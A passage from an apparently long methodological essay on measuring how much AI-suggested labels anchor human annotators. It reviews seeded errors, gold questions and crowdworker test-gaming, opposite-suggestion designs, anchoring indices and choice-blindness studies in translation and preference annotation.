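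Agreement between annotators cannot settle the question either. When the researchers calculated scores from the marks alone, the correlation between two annotators' scores rose from 0.33 without AI to 0.67 with it. They attribute the increase to both annotators starting from the same pre-filled marks.

#### Later translation campaigns

The method has since become easier to use. *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026) presents a free annotation tool that supports AI-filled marks and attention checks, and lets organisers watch the pass rate as work proceeds. WMT adopted the tool for its 2026 evaluation, though using it does not require AI-filled marks. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, 2025) reports that in the previous year's campaign, professional annotators marked errors and gave scores for most language pairs. For two pairs, they used a more detailed scheme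 that also records each error's type.

### What a check does to the next few items

Zouhar and colleagues also found that annotators accepted 84% of the AI's marks in the document just before each check and 73% in the document just after. The researchers interpret this drop as a slight loss of trust in the AI.

The drop is a problem for anyone trying to measure ordinary behaviour. The check was meant to show how closely annotators were paying attention, but it also changed how they treated the next document. They would be warier when they reached a second seeded error there than they were when they reached the first.

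The figures also give a rough idea of how long the effect lasts. Documents averaged about three passages, so with 12 checks per 100 passages, a check came up roughly every three documents. The document before a check was therefore usually only two or three documents after the previous check. If the wariness had lasted much longer than that, acceptance would still have been low in that document. Annotators also made about as many edits at the end of the task as at the beginning, which suggests that the effect did not build up. But the 84% acceptance rate may already be lower than it would have been without any checks.

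If acceptance falls to 73% for one document in three and is 84% in the others, the average is about 80%. With one check per 100 passages, or roughly every 36 documents, the average would be nearly 84%. Spacing out the seeded errors therefore keeps this drop from affecting most of the work.

#### Wariness and better judgement

For quality control, a drop in acceptance might be welcome, because annotators who have just caught the AI out may look harder for its other mistakes. But the 84% and 73% cover all of the AI's marks, right and wrong. Suppose a quarter of the marks are wrong. The same drop could then come about in very different ways:

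| | Right marks kept | Wrong marks kept | All marks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a check | 95% | 51% | 84% |
| After, if annotators judge the marks better | 95% | 7% | 73% |
| After, if they only reject more right marks | 80% | 51% | 73% |

The check has made the data much better in the second row and worse in the third. To tell these cases apart, an organiser would need to know which marks were right, which is hard to establish in translation. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reports that the best automatic systems in a 2025 competition scored only 9% to 13% on locating errors, compared with 47% for human annotators, on a measure that combines precision and completeness. These were different systems from the one Zouhar and colleagues used, but the scores suggest that many AI marks would not match an expert's, and that two experts would often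 disagree as well. The 84% acceptance before a check may therefore include many wrong marks.

It is also unclear what made the annotators wary. The guidelines mentioned neither planted errors nor mistakes by the AI. A professional translator who reads "squirrels are never" may conclude that the AI is unreliable, or may realise that no modern translation system writes like that and that this is a test. An organiser could separate these explanations by having the AI mark the nonsense phrase for a randomly chosen half of the annotators. Both halves would see an obvious test, but only the other half would see the AI miss the phrase. If acceptance dropped equally in both, the cause would be the feeling of being watched.

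### Telling workers when they have failed a test

Hettiachchi and colleagues studied what happens when workers find out which items were tests. Their workers, recruited on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk, drew boxes around every face in 140 photographs, each containing one to 14 faces. After some photographs, the workers saw the correct boxes next to their own, with a count of the faces they had missed. The researchers call this visible gold. They scored each box by dividing the area it shared with the correct box by the total area the two boxes covered. A missed face scored zero.

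| Feedback | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 73.7 |
| On a fixed number of photographs at the start | 75.5 |
| On one photograph in five throughout | 75.5 |
| Often at first, then on one in 20 | 75.7 |
| Improved version | 79.3 |

The first three kinds of feedback improved the average by about two points. Quality declined as workers completed more photographs if they received no feedback or feedback only at the start, but it stayed steady if the feedback continued. The benefit of initial training therefore seems to wear off, but occasional reminders can maintain it. The schedule that began with frequent feedback used only 11 test photographs in the first 100, compared with 20 for the regular schedule.

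The improved version added a running accuracy score at the top of the screen and bonuses for good work. A worker who failed a test got another one immediately, and the system could block a worker after three failures in a row. The researchers cannot say which of these changes raised the score. Blocking may have raised it by removing weak workers, without making anyone more careful. In an earlier comparison, results did not differ significantly between warning workers who did badly and paying bonuses to those who did well.

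The study shows that feedback can sustain effort, but it didn't test whether feedback reduces anchoring, because none of these workers saw a machine's suggestions. An organiser could test this by showing annotators seeded errors with feedback during training, then planting hidden errors of a different kind over the following weeks. The later errors need to be different because annotators may otherwise learn to spot only the training examples. Hettiachchi and colleagues mention earlier research in which the choice of training examples introduced its own bias.

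### When workers recognise the tests

A worker who recognises a test can concentrate on it and hurry through everything else. Oleson and colleagues describe a series of jobs that reused test items. In the first job, one group of workers could not pass the tests, so the company counted little or none of their work, and accuracy was 97%. By the fourth job, the group had learned the test items and could pass while submitting poor work on the rest, and accuracy fell to 85%.

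They offer a formula for how many test items would prevent this:

number of test items = X × P ÷ (N − G)

X is the number of tasks in the job, P the largest share that one worker may complete, N the number of items on a page, and G the number of those that are tests. For 1,000 tasks, a limit of 33% per worker and one test on each page of ten, the formula gives 330 ÷ 9, or about 37. A worker who reaches the limit fills 37 pages, so 37 tests are enough to avoid showing them the same one twice. The formula counts pages, so with two tests on every page the organiser would have to double the result.

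Even 37 test items may not stay secret if workers compare notes. If the job needs three answers for each of the 1,000 tasks, workers will fill about 333 pages in total. Each test item will then appear nine times on average, while an ordinary item appears only three times, so any item that four or more workers have seen is probably a test.

Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters Is Gold*, showed that workers could automate this kind of detection. They designed a browser plug-in that shares information between workers through a server and estimates which parts of a job are likely to be gold questions. The method exploits the limited size of the gold set, and they found that it still worked against various forms of randomisation and against programmatic gold. Their follow-up, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, reports that workers who used the plug-in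 spent more time on the items it flagged but did not neglect the others, so the overall quality of their work went up.

CrowdFlower's workers behaved very differently, perhaps because they were trying to get poor work past the tests, but the test results would be misleading in both cases. If annotators normally accept 40% of wrong suggestions, but recognise half of the seeded errors and correct all of those, the measured acceptance rate is 20%. The organiser would think annotators were accepting half as many errors as before, when they might be accepting just as many of the machine's own mistakes, or more.

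In pre-annotation, an organiser can plant a new error each time, so that no seed appears unusually often and workers who compare notes have fewer clues. They could still notice if the machine's suggestion for the same item differed between workers, or if an error was too absurd for the machine to have made. Visible gold is the hardest to keep secret because workers learn from the feedback which items are tests and can tell others.

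If annotators take much longer to correct seeded errors than similar natural errors, they may have recognised the seeded ones. Comparing seeded errors with ordinary items would be less useful, because rejecting any wrong suggestion takes extra time.

### Screening a worker and measuring a group

Obvious seeded errors are enough to screen out careless workers, but measuring how far a whole group follows the machine requires errors like those the machine actually makes. Feedback gives workers a chance to improve, so it suits screening better than measurement.

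Screening also requires more seeds per person than organisers may expect. Suppose that a careful annotator accepts 20% of seeded errors and a careless one 60%, and that each decision is independent. The table compares two rules for blocking annotators.

| Rule | Careful annotators blocked | Careless annotators missed |
|---|---|---|
| Block after accepting 3 or more of 5 seeds | 6% | 32% |
| Block after accepting 8 or more of 20 seeds | 3% | 2% |

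If ten of 100 annotators are careless, the rule based on five seeds will block about seven of them, along with about five of the 90 careful ones. More than 40% of the people who lose the work would therefore be careful annotators. Oleson and colleagues propose using test results to set wages as well as to block workers, so careful people could lose pay in the same way.

Blocking careless annotators also changes the group being measured. In this example, the average acceptance rate is 24% for all 100 annotators and 20% after the careless ones are blocked. The lower rate describes the people who will do the rest of the work, while the higher one is a guide to what to expect from new recruits. Workers may also leave on their own. Hettiachchi and colleagues saw many people quit after a few photographs when they received visible gold, and took this as a sign that the quality checks were driving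 some workers away.

### Logging, restoring and paying for seeds

A seeded error that an annotator accepts will end up in the finished dataset unless somebody removes it. Suppose a tool is wrong on 5% of 10,000 items, the organiser replaces its suggestions on 500 randomly chosen items with errors, and annotators accept 40% of all wrong suggestions. They will accept about 190 of the tool's own errors and 200 of the planted ones, so leaving the seeds in would roughly double the number of accepted errors.

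To keep seeds from leaving wrong labels in the released data, the organiser should record every seed when planting it. The record should include the machine's original suggestion, the error that replaced it, the correct label, who saw the seed and when. Before releasing the data, the organiser can restore the correct labels, including on items where the annotator rejected the seed but chose another wrong label. If nobody knew the correct label beforehand, someone has to label the item again without seeing the seed.

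When the organiser has altered the item itself, they must remove the whole item rather than just restore the label. A score for "He postponed the meeting squirrels are never", for example, describes a translation that no system produced. Keeping tests in a separate part of the dataset makes them easy to remove. *In the Blind* (2026), which analyses the results of the 2026 WMT evaluation, counts 102,060 annotation items outside the pools for tutorials and attention checks.

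Removing the seeds does not undo their effect on other items. In the translation experiment, annotators accepted fewer marks in the document that followed a check, and those decisions remain in the data. An organiser who records when each seed appeared can compare the labels that follow a seed with the rest. If the tool retrains on annotators' labels, the organiser must also keep seeded items out of the training data until they have correct labels, so that the tool does not learn the planted errors.

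Test items need maintenance as well. Google's *Method and System for Identifying and Maintaining Gold Units*, another patent application, describes software that regularly removes gold questions that are old or have proved too subjective. Workers are more likely to have learned about old seeds, and subjective ones may penalise people for reasonable disagreement. But changing the seeds makes acceptance rates harder to compare over time, since a fall may only mean that the new errors are more obvious. Reserving a few hidden seeds for annotators who have never seen them provides a fixed point of comparison.

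Annotators should receive the same pay for test items as for any other work, so seeds have a direct cost. At 52 seconds each, 12 checks per 100 passages take about ten minutes. A campaign of 100,000 passages would need 12,000 checks, or about 173 hours of a professional translator's time. Planting errors on items that still need labels does not save much, because someone else then has to supply the correct label. Either way, each seed requires roughly one extra annotation.

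## Judgements without a right answer: opinions and preferences

An organiser can deliberately suggest a wrong answer only if they know the right one, and some annotation tasks have no right answer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, AI developers train chatbots on people's choices between two responses to the same question. Two careful annotators may prefer different responses, and they may also disagree about whether a message is sarcastic.

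Treating the majority's answer as the truth doesn't solve the problem. Suppose 100 annotators read the message "Great, another update" without a suggestion, and 60 call it sarcastic and 40 sincere. The organiser might then treat "sarcastic" as correct and plant "sincere" as an error. Even if the suggestion influenced nobody, 40 annotators would accept it. The organiser would count those 40 as anchored and the other 60 as having resisted the machine, although all 100 had only given their own opinion.

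Annotators sometimes disagree because they interpret the question differently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. They also argue that some labels reflect no preference, because annotators have to choose even when they have no view.

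### Opposite suggestions on the same item

Instead of planting an error, the organiser can show different annotators opposite suggestions for the same item, chosen at random, and compare their answers:

pull of the suggestion = P(A chosen, with A suggested) − P(A chosen, with B suggested)

Suppose annotators compare two chatbot answers, A and B. Half of them see A marked as the machine's choice, and 70% of them choose A. The other half see B marked, and 46% of them choose A. The pull is 70 − 46 = 24 percentage points.

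This calculation needs no right answer. Because the organiser forms the groups at random, about the same share of each would choose A if the suggestions had no influence. A difference larger than chance would produce must therefore come from the suggestions. If nobody deliberately chooses the answer the machine didn't suggest, 46% of annotators choose A whatever it suggests, 30% choose B whatever it suggests, and 24% choose whichever answer it suggests.

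The pull is larger than excess acceptance, which compares a suggestion with no suggestion. For example, if 60% of annotators choose A unaided, suggesting A might add 10 points to A's share and suggesting B might add 14 points to B's. The pull would then be 24 points, because with only two possible answers it always equals the sum of the two excess acceptances. The organiser should therefore halve the pull before comparing it with an excess acceptance.

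The larger contrast makes the effect easier to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 70% and 46%, a study needs about 60 independent decisions per group, compared with about 350 for the difference between 70% and 60%. But both suggestions have to be believable, or the test will mostly measure how annotators react to an absurd one.

A large pull toward the suggestions does not prove that they made the labels worse, since a suggestion may draw attention to something the annotator had missed. But if the purpose is to find out what people think, the pull is still a problem, because the labels partly reflect the machine's suggestions.

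#### Opposite advice on a moral dilemma

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, used this design on a question that philosophers still dispute. They asked participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five people. Before answering, participants read advice for or against pushing him, with or without reasons. The advice came from ChatGPT, but some participants were told it came from a moral adviser.

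| Stated source | Reasons given | Approved, advised to push | Approved, advised not to | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |
| Moral adviser | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral adviser | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |

Giving reasons made no significant difference. Nobody answered without advice, so the experiment cannot show which advice moved people more. Most people in other studies oppose pushing the stranger, which suggests that the advice to push had the larger effect.

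The analysis covers only the 1,269 people who could later identify both the advice and its source. Of these, 681 had read advice to push and 588 advice not to. If the researchers assigned equal numbers to each, chance would not usually produce a gap that large, so the exclusions may have made the groups less alike. But they can't explain the whole result, because even if 93 more people had read the advice not to push and all of them had approved of pushing, approval in that group would have risen only to about a third.

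Each participant judged one dramatic dilemma, and many people may have welcomed guidance on it. An annotator who compares hundreds of chatbot answers may be influenced less by the machine's suggestions, or may check less and follow them more.

### Numerical scores and the anchoring index

When annotators give scores instead of choosing labels, the organiser can show some of them a high suggestion and others a low one. Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, proposed a measure for this kind of comparison:

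anchoring index = (median answer with high anchor − median answer with low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the answers moved as far apart as the anchors. Suppose annotators rate a chatbot's answer for helpfulness from 0 to 100. Those who see a machine score of 80 give a median rating of 70, and those who see a score of 40 give a median rating of 52. The index is (70 − 52) ÷ (80 − 40) = 0.45.

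The organiser can also compare each group with annotators who saw no score. If the median without a score is 65, the low score lowered the median by 13 of a possible 25 points, and the high score raised it by 5 of a possible 15. The low score therefore had more influence, which can't be seen from the overall index alone.

Jacowitz and Kahneman chose their anchors by first asking a calibration group to estimate quantities, such as the length of the Mississippi, without any anchor. They then set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates. According to *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), which reconstructs the experiment, 53 students did the calibration and 103 others saw the anchors, across 15 quantities. An organiser who does the same with annotators' unaided scores gets two suggestions that some people would have given anyway.

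*Fooling with facts* (Yasseri and Reher, 2019) gives the average index in that experiment as 0.49 and reports 0.61 for a mobile game. Players of the game predicted quantities such as flight times and share prices, and some first saw a high or a low figure from the recent past. These hints were true and relevant, so following them was partly sensible. Predictions shifted more when the hint was presented as a staff member's prediction, which is closer to a machine's suggested score. The effect also grew with the gap between the two hints and then levelled off, so an index means little unless the organiser reports how far apart the anchors were.

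A single anchor is harder to interpret. Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020), in *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, asked 77 crowdworkers to rate chatbot replies on a scale with no fixed limits. Some saw a reference reply scored 100. Their ratings were closer to 100 and more consistent with each other than those of people who saw no reference. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, but the reference also told people what scale to use, and without it one person's 10 could mean the same as another's 500. Adding a second group with a reference score of 50 would not separate these explanations, because people who used the reference only to set their scale would also halve their ratings. A fixed scale mostly avoids this problem.

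### Language-model suggestions in subjective annotation

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured how much a language model's suggestions change the labels in a task that depends on interpretation. They recruited 410 annotators through Prolific and collected over 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic. Five people labelled each quote, marking which of 20 themes it contained, such as "mistrust or skepticism".

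One group worked without suggestions. A second saw GPT-4's suggested themes listed under the quote, a third saw the same list with a note that it came from an AI, and a fourth saw the suggested themes already highlighted. The table shows what share of GPT-4's suggested themes the annotators also chose.

| Annotators who had to agree | No suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
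| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The suggestions didn't save time. Annotators averaged 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although those who saw suggestions also had to rate their helpfulness. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the task better, but they did not do significantly better on questions that checked their understanding. The questions were too easy to reveal a subtle change.

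Some of the shift may be an improvement. An annotator who has to consider 20 themes for every quote will probably overlook a few, and a suggestion can remind them of one they would agree with. To measure how much of the shift depends on which themes the machine happens to suggest, an organiser could pick themes that only some unaided annotators chose and suggest each one to a random half of a new group.

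#### What happens when the labels become a test

Developers often use people's labels to test a model. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against the majority's labels on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and completeness. It averaged 0.47 against labels from people who had seen no suggestions and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions. The open model Llama 3.1 likewise rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Neither model had changed, so a developer who used the second set of labels would think that the models read these conversations much more like people than they do.

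Conclusions about the conversations would change too. Unaided annotators found the theme "basing decisions on data" in four of the 200 quotes. Annotators who saw GPT-4's list found it in 19, enough to make it look like one of the speakers' main reasons for their vaccination decisions.

The labels in a model's test set should therefore come from people who have not seen its suggestions. Using another model's suggestions instead is not safe either. Llama scored 0.62 when the researchers treated GPT-4's labels as the truth, so the two models agreed with each other more than either agreed with unaided people. Labels made with one model's help would probably inflate the other's score too.

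#### Why agreement between annotators is not enough

Some dataset makers check for anchoring by comparing agreement between annotators with and without suggestions. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026) describes a hate speech dataset whose annotators saw hints from a model. When the same annotators labelled 500 new items without hints, their chance-corrected agreement was 0.57, compared with 0.59 with hints. The paper concludes that the hints had a negligible effect.

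An unchanged agreement rate does not show that the hints had no effect, because annotators can agree equally often on different labels. For instance, the hints might have led them to call more posts hateful without changing how often they agreed. The researchers could have tested this by giving the same items to some annotators with hints and to others without, then comparing how often each group's labels matched the model's.

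### Preference pairs with a planted fault

Many preference tasks are partly factual. Suppose two chatbot answers help a user plan a trip to Australia, and the organiser changes one of them to say that Sydney is the capital. The screen shows a machine score that favours the altered answer. An annotator who chooses that answer may have missed the error or trusted the score, or may have noticed the error and still preferred the answer because its itinerary was better.

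To separate these effects, the organiser can vary the fault and the score independently. Each annotator sees the answer with or without the fault, and a score that favours either that answer or its rival. The results might look like this:

| Share choosing the answer | Score favours it | Score favours its rival |
|---|---|---|
| Without the fault | 70% | 50% |
| With the fault | 60% | 25% |

The answer loses 25 points for the fault when the score is against it, but only 10 when the score is in its favour. The favourable score therefore reduces the loss by 15 points. Detecting an effect of this kind takes a large experiment, with about 310 independent decisions in each of the four cells for an 80% chance of finding it.

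Asking annotators whether either answer contains a factual error also helps, because that question has a right answer and the organiser can calculate an ordinary acceptance rate for it. The preference alone may reveal little about whether people noticed the fault. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that refusing to answer lowered people's overall scores the most, while factual errors lowered them much less. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) notes that people tend to judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are, so the two versions should also have the same tone.

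In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind studied the factual part of such judgements. Participants checked sentences written by a chatbot, with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. The researchers planted no errors, but they focused on 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence, and it was wrong on about 40% of them.

When the fact-checker was wrong, unaided participants were right 61.5% of the time. They did significantly worse if they saw its verdict along with its reasoning or its confidence level. Seeing the verdict alone did not significantly reduce their accuracy. Participants who saw only the search results and the quotations it had selected were right 64% of the time when it was wrong. They also improved when it was right, from 71.3% to 79.3%.

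Another group saw two arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was not. The arguments neither misled nor helped them, and the researchers suspect that people may have ignored both. Showing the same annotator both sides may therefore reduce anchoring without improving judgements.

### Swapping the annotator's own choice

An experimenter can also give annotators false information about their own choices. The psychologists Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues introduced this method in 2005. They asked people to choose between photographs of two faces, then secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for preferring a face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness.

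Wu (2026) tried the method on chatbot answers in *Aligning to Illusions*. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of answers and explained some of their choices on separate pages. On four of each person's pages, the answer they had rejected appeared under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants did not object to 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

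The figure probably overstates how often people were fooled. A swap counted as detected only if the participant wrote in the explanation that the answer was not the one they had chosen. Nothing on the page prompted them to say so, and they may have assumed that they had clicked the wrong button. When all the evidence is counted, including a questionnaire at the end, 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. In their explanations, some participants also described the answer they had originally chosen, even though the other one was on the screen.

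Many of the preferences were probably weak to begin with. Participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56% of pairs, while guessing would give 50%. People who can hardly tell two answers apart have little reason to notice a swap. A better test would therefore include some pairs on which nearly everyone agrees.

A missed swap differs from an accepted suggestion because the annotator has already made a choice and the original label is still on record. But the experiment suggests that an annotator's written explanation is poor evidence that a label reflects a considered preference, so asking annotators to justify their choices would not reliably show which ones a machine had influenced.

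Wu also reversed some of the labels used to train reward models, which are programs that predict which answer people will prefer. Reversing 10% at random lowered one model's accuracy by only 0.9 points, so developers are unlikely to notice from a reward model's accuracy that suggestions have shifted some of its training labels.

### Recording a first judgement

The simplest protection against anchoring is to collect the annotator's judgement before showing the machine's. Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) did this in *WhoSaidIt*, at the language-learning company Duolingo. Annotators read short sentences in 11 languages and decided what each implied about the speaker, for example whether the speaker was an adult or a vegetarian. The team compared these labels with a language model's only afterwards. A senior expert reviewed some of the disagreements and kept the annotator's label unless there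 was clear evidence against it.

This does not remove all of the model's influence. Each label was a yes or a no, so whenever the expert overruled an annotator who had disagreed with the model, the new label matched the model's. Reviewing disagreements can therefore only move the data towards the model, and it misses mistakes that the annotator and the model share. The expert also audited random items, which can catch some of these mistakes. The model had also helped refine the guidelines, though language experts reviewed its proposals.

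#### What a count of switches can show

If annotators give a first judgement, the organiser can also show them a suggestion afterwards and count how many switch to it. This needs no right answer, but some people change their minds without any suggestion. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated six of the choices over several sessions. On average, people changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the choice, and did so more often when the choice was difficult.

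Preferences between chatbot answers may be even less stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people who repeated 75 comparisons after three days chose the same answer 68% of the time. They were less consistent when they had initially found one answer only slightly better.

A count of switches therefore needs a control group that judges the item again without a suggestion, after the same interval. Suppose all the annotators in three random groups first chose B:

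| Shown before the second judgement | Switched to A |
|---|---|
| No suggestion | 15% |
| A suggested | 30% |
| B suggested | 8% |

Half of the switches in the second row would have happened anyway. Suggesting A caused a net 15% of annotators to switch, and suggesting B kept a net 7% from switching. An organiser who counted only switches towards the suggestion would miss the second effect, because those annotators appear not to have changed their minds.

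In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), fifty-three people rated moral scenarios, then discussed four of them with a chatbot that tried to make their judgements stricter or more lenient, and four with a control chatbot that did not. Their ratings moved in the intended direction after the persuasive conversations and did not change after the control conversations. The shift was larger two weeks later. Annotators who have taken part in such a test may therefore carry its influence into later work.

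Even with a control group, the count doesn't show why people switched. They may have deferred to the machine, or looked again and found a good reason to agree with it. The organiser can ask them, but Wu's participants readily gave reasons for choices they had not made. A low switch rate is also weak evidence about pre-filled labels, because people tend to defend a first answer, and annotators who start from a pre-filled label haven't given one.
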